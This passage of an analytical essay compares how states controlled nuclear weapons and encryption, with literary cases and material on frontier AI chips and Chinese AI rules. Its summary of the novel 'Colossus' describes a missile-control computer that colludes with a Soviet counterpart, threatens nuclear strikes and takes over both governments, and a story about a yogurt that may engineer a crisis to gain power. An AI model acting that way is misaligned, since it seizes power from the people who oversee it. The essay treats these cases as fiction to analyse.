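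But the empire still needs calculation and navigation. It gets them from people who train for years, such as the human computers known as mentats and the pilots of the Spacing Guild, who depend on spice. The Guild has a monopoly on travel between the stars, so the emperor cannot move an army without its consent. The ban has made the empire depend on a guild instead of machines. A real government that banned a technology would face the same problem, because it would depend on whoever did the work instead.

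In Liu Cixin's *Death's End* (2010), the public, rather than a ruler, removes the man who protects it. A more advanced civilisation, Trisolaris, wants to take over Earth. One man, Luo Ji, holds it off with a switch that would broadcast the position of Trisolaris's star to the rest of the galaxy, where other civilisations destroy any neighbour they find. The broadcast would also expose Earth. Luo Ji keeps watch for more than half a century and demands nothing, but people come to see him as a monster and a tyrant. To succeed him, they choose Cheng Xin, a kind and conscientious engineer, over candidates including Thomas Wade, a ruthless former intelligence chief. The Trisolarans attack within minutes of the handover, and Cheng Xin does not use the switch.

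The Trisolarans' decision to attack depended on how likely they thought the guardian was to use the switch. Suppose Trisolaris gains G if it attacks and nobody broadcasts, loses L if somebody does, and the guardian uses the switch with probability d. An attack is worthwhile if (1 − d)G is greater than dL, so d must be below G/(G + L). If the loss would be three times the gain, for example, the threshold is 0.25. In the novel, the Trisolarans estimated d at above 0.9 for Luo Ji and about 0.1 for Cheng Xin. They had also spent years appearing friendly, which made a frightening guardian seem unnecessary.

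In Liu Cixin's *Death's End*, Luo Ji can deter the enemy only because he seems willing to let two worlds die, and nobody wants to live under such a man. His success makes people less willing to accept him, because the enemy looks less dangerous with every quiet year. Officials arrest him as soon as he hands over the switch, on suspicion of having destroyed an inhabited star system when he tested his method. Like a ruler who has stepped down, he has nothing left to bargain with, and his treatment gives future guardians a reason never to give up the post.

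The catastrophe depends on an arrangement that a careful government would avoid. One person controls the switch, and that person changes at a time the enemy knows in advance. Sharing the decision among several people would remove this moment of weakness, but it might not deter the enemy any better, because more people would have the chance to refuse.

In Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), military commanders guard against a dangerous general by hiding from him that he is leading a real war. They train a gifted boy, Ender Wiggin, to fight an alien species. He destroys the aliens' home world while commanding real ships in what he thinks is a last series of simulations. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen because the general knows more than the ruler, whereas here the commanders know more than Ender. They can deceive him this way only once. After the victory he is the most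 famous commander alive and every faction on Earth could use him, so he leaves for a distant colony instead of going home.

### Partners who are not human

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because it trusts a machine more than people not to panic, tire or misread a signal. The designers seal it in a mountain where nobody can interfere with it, and the president announces this to the world as an advantage. Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines use their missiles to get it restored. They then act as one system and take command of both countries, explaining that their purpose was to prevent war.

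The president's reasoning is better than it looks in hindsight. An off switch would have given saboteurs a target, and the enemy might have doubted a threat that a frightened politician could cancel. Cheng Xin fails because she can choose not to act. Colossus doesn't have that weakness, but the people who removed human choice from the system also removed their own means of stopping it, which leaves them in the same position as Machiavelli's rulers who borrow foreign troops.

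Jones says little about why a missile computer would want to govern. A machine ordered to prevent war might find it useful to govern the people who start wars. But the plot also depends on Colossus becoming far more capable than its designers expected almost as soon as they switch it on, when they have already given it every missile. A government that handed over a few weapons at a time would have had some warning, unless the machine hid its intentions. The novel is therefore a better argument against delegation that cannot be reversed than against delegation in general.

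The television episode about the superintelligent yogurt is based on John Scalzi's comic story "When the Yogurt Took Over" (2010). In the story, the government gives up power in smaller steps than in the episode, from the lease on Ohio to supreme executive power. In the episode, the politicians laugh at the first request until the yogurt mentions China, according to Theme Ontology's *When the Yogurt Took Over*. After they depart from its plan for the national debt, the economy collapses within six months everywhere except Ohio. A decade later, people are living well under the yogurt's rule when it suddenly starts launching itself into space without them.

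It matters whether the yogurt intended the crisis. Carvalho says that it foresaw the government's lack of discipline and concocted the crisis to gain power. Theme Ontology's summary mentions no such scheme, so the yogurt it describes could be an honest adviser whose clients ignored a clear warning. The president cannot tell which is true because he cannot check the plan himself. Each of his decisions is defensible when he makes it. Giving up Ohio is a small concession if it keeps the yogurt out of Chinese hands, and once the country is in ruins, he has little left to bargain with. The threat from abroad leads the government to accept the yogurt's help on almost any terms.

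Carvalho reads the yogurt as a new human elite, which fits the bargaining well. He expects that governments under pressure from rival powers, and desperate for economic growth, will create a separate legal and regulatory sphere to speed up AI development. The lease on Ohio is a fair caricature of that. He also describes an elite that cuts its ties with everyone else, and an "AI black hole" in which the companies inside this sphere absorb much of the rest of the economy. He concludes that "AI oligarchy and tyranny may not be much better than AI Armageddon."

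The ending fits less well. People are prosperous when the yogurt leaves, but in Carvalho's worst case most of humanity is destitute or dead. A human elite would also find it harder to leave the planet and, unlike a single yogurt, would have rivals within its ranks. The text supports the ordinary reading of the story, as a warning about machines, about as well as it supports Carvalho's, so he has to argue for his forecast on other grounds, which he does.

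### An outsider who must not find out

*Project Lawful* is a very long online story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began in 2021 with a pseudonymous co-author, Lintamande. Its main character, Keltham, is a young man from a highly educated world called dath ilan. He dies in a plane crash and wakes up in another world, in Cheliax, a country whose queen governs in alliance with Hell. Keltham has no army and at first no magic, but he knows mathematics and science that could make Cheliax rich and powerful.

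Cheliax has tortured people for much less, but it wants Keltham to solve new problems, and a prisoner could teach badly, mislead his captors or stop trying, and they might not be able to tell. So the government deceives him by surrounding him with attractive, clever students, editing what he reads and presenting Cheliax as strict but decent. He works willingly for pay because he thinks he has made a fair bargain.

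The reasoning is sound for a while. Deception is a form of subordination that suits allies whose value lies in their judgement, since force works poorly on them and they may cooperate if they like what they see. But each lie restricts where Keltham may go and whom he may meet, and somebody has to keep the lies consistent. His lessons also largely teach people to notice when their beliefs are wrong. Cheliax needs its students to learn this but cannot let them apply it to Cheliax, which is a harsh version of the loyalty-competence trade-off. Keltham eventually sees through the deception and escapes. By then he knows what Hell is, and he sets out to gain enough power to threaten the gods with the destruction of the world.

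The leaders of dath ilan, Keltham's home world, have deliberately held back computing and hidden most of the planet's history from its people, while a small group works in secret on how to build AI safely. Ordinary citizens such as Keltham know that something is missing from the record but not why. This combines suppression for the public with subordination of the same technology for a few experts, and Mond's government could be described similarly. But dath ilan is meant to be admirable, and it has checks that Mond would never allow, such as a yearly festival at which its people practise overthrowing the government.

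Such a rehearsal is a safeguard against a ruler who grabs power openly, but it is less useful against one who conceals the facts that would make people want to rebel. The arrangement works in the story because its authors made the people who keep the secret honest and competent, and a real public would have no such assurance. Keltham grew up trusting officials who hid things for good reasons, and he takes a long time to notice that the officials in Cheliax are hiding things for bad ones.

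### Fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky had warned against relying on stories long before he wrote this one. People who hear about advanced AI often respond by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) observes that they treat the film as a historical case, as though its events had happened on another planet, even though they don't believe it. He once caught himself doing the same when someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

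A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes or admit ignorance, but an author has to choose one sequence of events and describe it in detail. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien ship, carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. Added details make a plot easier to believe but less likely to come true. If each of a story's six steps has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 12 per cent chance of happening, even though every step may seem plausible to a reader.

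Authors also choose plots that people will enjoy. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that films do not show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, although this may be far more probable than heroes repelling an invasion. For the same reason, a long novel is unlikely to be about an emperor who ends the threat from a rising duke by giving him a well-paid post at court. Shaddam IV, Zelazny's gods, the American president in *Colossus* and the queen of Cheliax all fail to keep hold of the power they feared or wanted, but this does not show that real rulers usually fail. Collections of famous historical cases have a similar bias, which a historian can correct by searching for the dull cases, but an invented history like that of *Dune* has no dull cases to find.

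The novels are still useful. Mond blocks inventions even though he has no rival who might replace him, which suggests a motive that Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out. In *Death's End*, a long peace is followed by contempt for the guardian and then a sudden attack, a sequence that someone studying only coups would miss. Readers can also find a policy's assumptions by asking what an author had to add to make it work. Huxley needed a world government, and Yudkowsky and Lintamande needed keepers of secrets who never abuse their position.

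A motive or sequence taken from a novel is only a hypothesis. Koga Sudduth's finding about when dictators purge their rivals is some evidence of how often rulers behave like Shaddam, because it comes from real dictators. Yudkowsky worries most that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imagination. Someone whose idea of the danger comes from *Colossus* will watch for a machine that seizes every missile in its first week, and may pay less attention to a government that leases out Ohio.

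## How did states keep hold of nuclear weapons, and why did they fail with encryption?

Unlike the fictional president in *Colossus*, who gives his missiles to a computer because he fears that people will panic, real American presidents kept nuclear weapons in human hands. They relied on laws, guards and locks, and on the whole they succeeded. In the 1990s the US government also tried to keep strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, out of foreign and criminal hands, but it had largely given up by 2000.

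### The Atomic Energy Act

A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It transferred the bomb from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission owned all the country's fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, and every plant that could make enough of it for a weapon. Anyone who already owned fissile material lost ownership but was compensated. The Act also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making bombs or fissile material and required inventors to report such inventions to the Commission.

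Congress treated knowledge just as strictly. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. The definition applies no matter who wrote the data down or whether an official has stamped it secret, so a physicist who works out a bomb design at home creates a secret document by writing it down. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it.

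Most of the exemptions depended on purpose, which suggests that Congress was mainly worried about danger to the public. The Commission had to supply researchers with fissile material in amounts too small for a bomb, and to take it back from anyone who ignored the safety rules. But the Act also required the FBI to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who wanted access to secrets. In 1954 the Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs and had later argued against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb.

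Britain had sent scientists to work on the bomb, and in 1943 Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill continued cooperation. Few members of Congress knew of this agreement when they voted for the Act, which made no exception for a wartime partner. The Commission could not give fissile material to any foreign government, and it could not exchange information even on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. It might have done so without the Act, since its ministers wanted the status as well as the weapon, but the Act removed their main reason to wait. Congress began to loosen the restrictions with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some restricted data to be shared with other nations under conditions, and close cooperation with Britain resumed in 1958.

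### The Baruch Plan

American officials knew that their monopoly would not last, so in 1946 they also proposed shared control by agreement. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's fissile material. The committee did not think inspection and policing would be enough, according to an article from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The Authority would also do its own research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee feared that a body concerned only with enforcement would know too little to recognise new threats.

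The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, after adding penalties for violators. According to a US Energy Department history, he insisted that Security Council members not be able to veto these penalties. The Soviet Union, which could expect to lose most UN votes, insisted on keeping its veto.

The order of events, a commitment problem between governments, was just as hard to settle. Under the American offer, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes it, the United States would give up its bombs once the Authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build one. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to abandon its own programme first and trust the Americans to disarm later. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse, that states ban and destroy the weapons before a working inspection system existed.

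The UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on cables from Stalin's papers, shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that November. It questions whether he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable, because in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If so, no compromise over the veto or the timetable could have saved the plan. Gromyko had taken part in the failure, so he had some motive to call it inevitable, but the Soviet test of August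 1949 supports his account.

### Always and never

A government that owns nuclear weapons still has to entrust them to soldiers. Leaders want the weapons always to work when they give an order and never to go off without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Most safeguards against unauthorised use also add a step to authorised use. Suppose a launch requires a message to get through, a code to work and two officers to obey. If each of these four things independently has a 95 per cent chance of happening in wartime, the weapon fires only 81 per cent of the time.

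The first safeguard was civilian custody. The Commission stored the fissile cores, while the air force had only the bombers and bomb casings. When the military asked for the cores in 1948, Truman refused, saying that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use a bomb. This arrangement would have delayed any attack, because crews had to collect the cores first, and an enemy who destroyed a few stores could have disarmed the country. Truman released nine cores to the air force in 1951, during the Korean War, and over the next decade the military took custody of most of the stockpile. By then Soviet bombers could arrive within hours, and newer weapons had their cores sealed inside, so civilians could no longer store the cores separately.

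The United States partly replaced physical custody of its nuclear weapons with locks. By 1960 allied aircraft in Europe stood ready with American bombs aboard, and visiting members of Congress were alarmed to find a lone American sentry guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. The early versions were combination locks, while later ones sit deep inside the weapon and disable it after several wrong attempts.

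Locking a weapon reduces readiness less than storing it far away, but the lock can fail, and the code has to reach the troops even after an enemy has attacked communications. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the air force avoided this problem by setting the launch codes of its land-based missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The air force has denied it. The navy kept such locks off its missile submarines during the Cold War because a submerged crew might never receive the code. Instead, it required several people to act together, which protects against one rogue officer but not against a crew that agrees to launch without authorization.

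Eisenhower had already given up some control for the sake of readiness. In the late 1950s he authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they were under attack and could not reach him. This meant an enemy could not prevent retaliation just by killing the president, but also that an officer could start a nuclear war if he wrongly concluded that Washington had been destroyed.

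No American officer is known to have fired a nuclear weapon without authority. Coded locks ease the guardianship dilemma by making it harder for disloyal officers to use the weapons they guard. Ottoman sultans had no similar way to disable their janissaries' muskets. Luck also helped prevent accidental explosions. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode.

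### Secret inventions

The Commission could control physicists fairly easily because it employed or supplied most of them. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extends secrecy even to inventors with no connection to the government. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes the process. The Patent Office screens every application against a list of sensitive subjects and sends possible matches to a defence agency. If the agency judges that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who discloses it risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime, the order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

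The current list of subjects is secret. The 1971 list, which the government has released, included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can claim compensation, though a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real".

At the end of September 2024, the latest date with an official count, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier, according to Patent Office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patents, gives a later, unofficial total of 6,543.

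These numbers overstate how much private invention the state suppresses, because most of the orders cover work by the government's own staff and contractors. Private inventors received an average of about 15 orders a year over the five years to 2024, and none in 2024. The Act also applies only to people who seek a patent, so it misses anyone who publishes first or keeps the invention as a trade secret. Nestor argues that the system has become leakier since 2013, when a change in patent law gave inventors more room to disclose inventions before filing.

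In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, obtained a secrecy order on the Phasorphone, a device that scrambled telephone calls. The inventors went to the press, and the agency lifted the order within months. Ordinary people were becoming able to invent encryption, and the government had little practice in dealing with them.

### How encryption escaped

An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, a string of binary digits (bits). Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. During the Cold War the main users of encryption were soldiers, spies and diplomats, and American law classed it as a munition. Exporters needed a licence, and the NSA advised on who should get one.

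This became awkward once companies wanted to sell software that protected customers' messages and payments. By the early 1990s officials readily approved mass-market programs for export only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one such key in eight days with about 120 computers, and foreign customers could see that they were buying the weak version.

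The knowledge needed for strong encryption was already public. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line anyone could tap. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave anyone with a personal computer encryption that the government could not expect to break. Copies soon appeared abroad. The US government spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, which readers could carry out of the country and type or scan into a computer.

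In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried subordination instead, with the Clipper chip. The chip would give people strong encryption on their telephones, while the government kept a spare key to each one.

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a permanent secret key. Two government agencies each held half of that key, and neither half was any use alone.
2. When two people made a call, their telephones agreed on a fresh key for that conversation.
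3. The chip locked a copy of the conversation key with its own permanent key, added its serial number and sent the package along with the call.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, collect the two halves, unlock the conversation key and listen.

Splitting the key was a sensible protection against one corrupt official, but the public still had to trust both agencies. The chip's cipher was also secret, so outside experts could not check it properly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round the scheme. The receiving chip accepted the package if it passed a check with only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying fake packages until one passed. The police could not use a fake package to decrypt the message. Finding one took about 40 minutes on the equipment he tested, which was too slow for a telephone call but fast enough for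 an e-mail.

Clipper would probably have failed even if Blaze had not found a flaw in it. It was voluntary, so criminals could use PGP instead, and foreign companies had no reason to buy telephones whose keys the US government held. Few people outside the government bought the telephones.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The appeal court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The case put pressure on the government but left no binding decision.

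The export controls were also becoming harder to defend commercially. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The controls could still block sales by American companies, but they could no longer stop foreigners from buying encryption elsewhere. New rules in January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and let programmers post public code after notifying the government.

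Although the policy failed, intelligence agencies kept some of their ability to read encrypted communications. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how the NSA had long worked to get around encryption, partly by influencing technical standards and partly by working with companies. The export controls also did damage after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites, including some run by the American government, into using weak keys left over from the export rules of the 1990s.

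### Five features

Five features help to explain the difference between the two cases. They also give a rough score for frontier AI.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons, late 1940s | Encryption, 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Helps control: fissile material | Hinders control: any computer will do | Helps control of training: advanced chips |
| Number of producers | Helps: one state, then two | Hinders: hundreds of products | Mixed: few leaders, but others publish capable models |
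| Private commercial demand | Helps: none for bombs | Hinders: strong | Hinders: very strong |
| Ease of copying | Helps: each bomb needs new material | Hinders: free and instant | Mixed: easy once a model is public |
| Visible danger | Helps: Hiroshima | Hinders: hard to see | Mixed: experts disagree |

Nuclear weapons and encryption differ on all five features, so comparing them cannot show which feature matters most. The history of the bomb is more helpful. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, even though the bomb's secrets leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and in 1979 the US government abandoned its attempt to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining the hydrogen bomb after others published similar material. Nuclear power also created commercial demand. Congress dropped the requirement of government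 ownership in 1964, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile, but the government kept control through licences.

This suggests that scarce material did more to preserve control than secrecy or the lack of a market. Scarcity was not the only cause, since Germany and Japan could have built bombs but chose to rely on American protection, and most countries promised by treaty not to build any.

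The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machines those factories need. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Very few organisations can train such a model, and they find it hard to hide the work.

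Running a finished model is much easier to hide, since it may need only a few chips. A model's weights, a very long list of numbers, store what it has learned. Companies that release open-weight models let anyone download that list. Barnett puts the size of the leading ones at about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours. A company that keeps its weights private can still cut off its customers, which the makers of PGP could not do, but a government that wants to use this control has to act before the weights get out. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but Barnett points out that a country that deleted a dangerous model might have no way to convince its rivals that it had kept no copy.

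The scarcity may not last either. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and nothing else changes, it would need only eight after about nine years at the slow rate, or after a little over two years at the fast rate. These are extrapolations from a wide range of estimates, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb never fell in a similar way. Better centrifuges did make enrichment cheaper, which helped Pakistan get the bomb, but that took decades.

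Commercial demand hinders control of AI more than it hindered control of nuclear power, because firms and consumers already use the same kind of model that worries the government. The companies that make these models and their customers would therefore resist a strict rule. A state AI project like the wartime bomb programme, which some people propose, would be harder to arrange than the original because the bomb had no commercial users in 1942.

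People disagree most about how dangerous AI is. After Hiroshima, nobody had to argue that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. The American government took one AI model seriously enough to place export controls on it in June 2026, but researchers still dispute how much harm such systems could do and how soon. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development. He urges governments to start tracking chips before the evidence is conclusive, because they may not notice when control becomes impossible.

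Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw the opposite lesson in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think attempts to stop AI from spreading will be hard to enforce and will leave power with a few companies, so they would rather strengthen defences against misuse. Barnett has the better case for the next few years, while training still needs warehouses full of chips, except on models whose weights are already public. With those models, a government is in much the same position as the officials who investigated Zimmermann.

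## Do authoritarian governments fear digital technology or use it to stay in power?

While the US government was trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners, authoritarian governments had to decide whether to let their people use the internet. A country without it would fall behind in trade and science, but citizens could use it to read foreign news and organise against the government. This choice between the gains from an information technology and the opposition it may help to organise is known as the dictator's dilemma.

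George Shultz, the American secretary of state, described the problem in 1985, and Christopher Kedzie, a doctoral fellow at the RAND Graduate School, gave it this name in his 1997 dissertation. In a 1995 presentation excerpted by Elon University, Kedzie argued that networks let citizens coordinate, learn that others live better under democracy, and tell the world about their own government's abuses. His evidence was a strong correlation between e-mail use in 1993 and ratings of political freedom. He did not claim to know which caused the other, and free countries may have gone online sooner.

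### Which autocrats let the internet in

Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, found that autocracies took up the internet more slowly than democracies. In 2000, 12 per cent of people in the average democracy used it, against 2 per cent in the average autocracy. Wealth explains only part of that gap, since the figures among middle-income countries were 6 and 2 per cent. Her main estimates follow each country from 1991 to 2001 and control for income, population and the share of people in urban areas. On a scale of political institutions from −10 to 10, each point towards democracy was associated with about 3 per cent more users, so a ten-point move would correspond to about a third more.

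Milner reasons, as Acemoglu and Robinson do, that people who expect to lose power because of a technology will obstruct it. She lists eight ways to obstruct the internet, from filters and internet police to high prices. Jordan taxed access so heavily that fewer than 30,000 people were online around 2000. Cuba let only a few public institutions connect. An autocracy could also fall behind in internet adoption without trying to keep the internet out, because censorship makes a network less useful to join. Investors also hesitate because an autocrat cannot credibly promise not to tighten the rules later.

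Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, studied only autocracies, from 1993 to 2010, and found that those that censored the press more heavily expanded the internet faster. If rulers feared the internet, the heaviest censors should have expanded it most slowly. A ten-point rise in press censorship, on a 100-point scale, went with about 0.3 percentage points more of the population online, when the average share online was around 5 per cent. Internet growth did not predict later censorship, which makes it less likely that internet growth led to censorship.

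These results are compatible because democracies can lead in adoption overall even if, among autocracies, the most controlling governments are the keenest adopters. Rød and Weidmann also cover a later period, when governments had better tools for filtering and tracking. A state telephone company that connects every user can see who reads what, and a government can arrest one blogger to warn the others.

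Rød and Weidmann found no effect of internet use on moves towards democracy. Between 2006 and 2010, nine of the less connected autocracies became more democratic and none became less so. Among the better connected, five moved towards democracy and six away from it, with Kyrgyzstan doing both. These counts are small and don't account for other differences between the countries. *From the Web to the Streets* (2017) reports that internet use did make protests more likely under authoritarian rule. Kedzie may have been right that networks help people coordinate, but wrong to expect that coordination would usually be enough to change the government.

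### The Soviet network that ministries stopped

The Soviet Union had a chance to build a national computer network decades earlier. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, proposed letting civilian planners use military computers when the army did not need them. The army rejected the idea and Kitov lost his post. Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, took up the idea in 1962 with a plan later known as OGAS, the Russian acronym for a national automated system for managing the economy. A centre in Moscow would connect to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 local ones. Factories would report their stocks and output, and planners would adjust production without waiting for paper returns.

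A Soviet leader worried about losing control should have wanted OGAS, even though a government that locked up its photocopiers had reason to fear a computer network. OGAS would have connected factories and offices rather than private citizens, and it would have given Moscow more information about the provinces.

In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between ministries. The Central Statistical Administration and the Ministry of Finance each feared that the other would run the system. When the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, considered the plan on 1 October 1970, neither Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, nor Alexei Kosygin, the premier, attended. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, said that computers could do simpler jobs, such as controlling the lights and music in henhouses to make hens lay more eggs. Peters also relates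 a story that Garbuzov had privately threatened to obstruct the reform if the statisticians stayed in charge of it. The Politburo approved more computer centres but not the network to join them, and ministries went on building systems that could not exchange data.

Peters's explanation fits the evidence better than fear of the public, although cost and poor equipment would have hampered the project anyway. Fear of losing power may still have played a part, because the ministers belonged to the governing elite and were protecting their own positions. Factory managers had a similar motive, since many hid spare capacity from the planners to get easier targets. The political replacement effect can explain the refusal if it is applied to ministries and managers rather than to the Soviet leadership as a single ruler.

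### Facial recognition in China

China's local police have eagerly bought a more recent technology, facial-recognition software. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether the software helps the government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases help the companies that make it.

They combined three sets of records:

- 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news reports;
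- nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies;
- the software that 7,837 such companies registered with the government.

In one of the contracts, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

The researchers compared each prefecture, a unit of local government between a province and a county, with itself over time. They estimate that about 18 more incidents of unrest in a quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 more security contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Police also bought more cameras after unrest. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those hired were desk staff.

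A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a city also protest, but it is unlikely to affect the city's police budget in other ways. Unrest predicted from the weather increased software purchases by more than their first estimate suggested.

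It is harder to tell whether the software works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore compared how much unrest rose in places with different amounts of software when the weather favoured protest. In prefectures with one standard deviation more software, the rise was about a quarter smaller. Adding cameras to the software cut the rise by at least half, but cameras alone had no clear effect. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools also had no clear effect, which suggests that a general enthusiasm for technology does not explain the result.

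This is the weakest part of the study. Unlike the weather, the stock of software is not close to random, and in two of the four versions of the main test the result is statistically significant only by the loosest conventional standard. In the test with cameras, places with more software and cameras had more unrest in average weather. That probably reflects where police buy such equipment, but it means the study doesn't show that heavily watched places are quieter overall.

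The effect on companies is clearer. After winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49 per cent, and about five of these were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that the police gave companies access to data as well as money. Such contracts also made a company more likely to start exporting, by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with contracts from other agencies in places with similar unrest. The researchers found no sign that companies without contracts suffered. But the number of registered products is a poor measure of their importance. And when the researchers allowed for the size of the company and the contract, the advantage of a security contract over other government contracts fell from about ten products to four, which in one of two versions of the analysis was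 not clearly different from zero.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that innovation never makes a ruler harder to replace. Facial recognition seems to have that effect, so a ruler has a political reason to buy it as well as an economic one. Beraja and colleagues add that a government that needs the technology may be more believable when it promises not to seize the companies that make it. They do not claim that AI is the main source of China's stability, or that repression is the main source of its success in AI.

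### How China commands its AI companies

The Chinese government controls chatbots, which give information to the public, more strictly than facial recognition, which gives the police information about the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require such services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or break up the country, along with discriminatory, violent and obscene material. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

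The Measures exempt companies and institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the restrictions depend on whether the public can see the model's output rather than on how capable the model is. A government mainly worried that AI might help someone build a weapon would have less reason to include that exemption.

A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, explains how to comply. Companies must sample their training data and discard any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. They also need a set of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. But it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid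 politics altogether.

By the end of March 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had registered 346 generative AI services. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Under an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, the state is to support AI research and supervise AI more closely.

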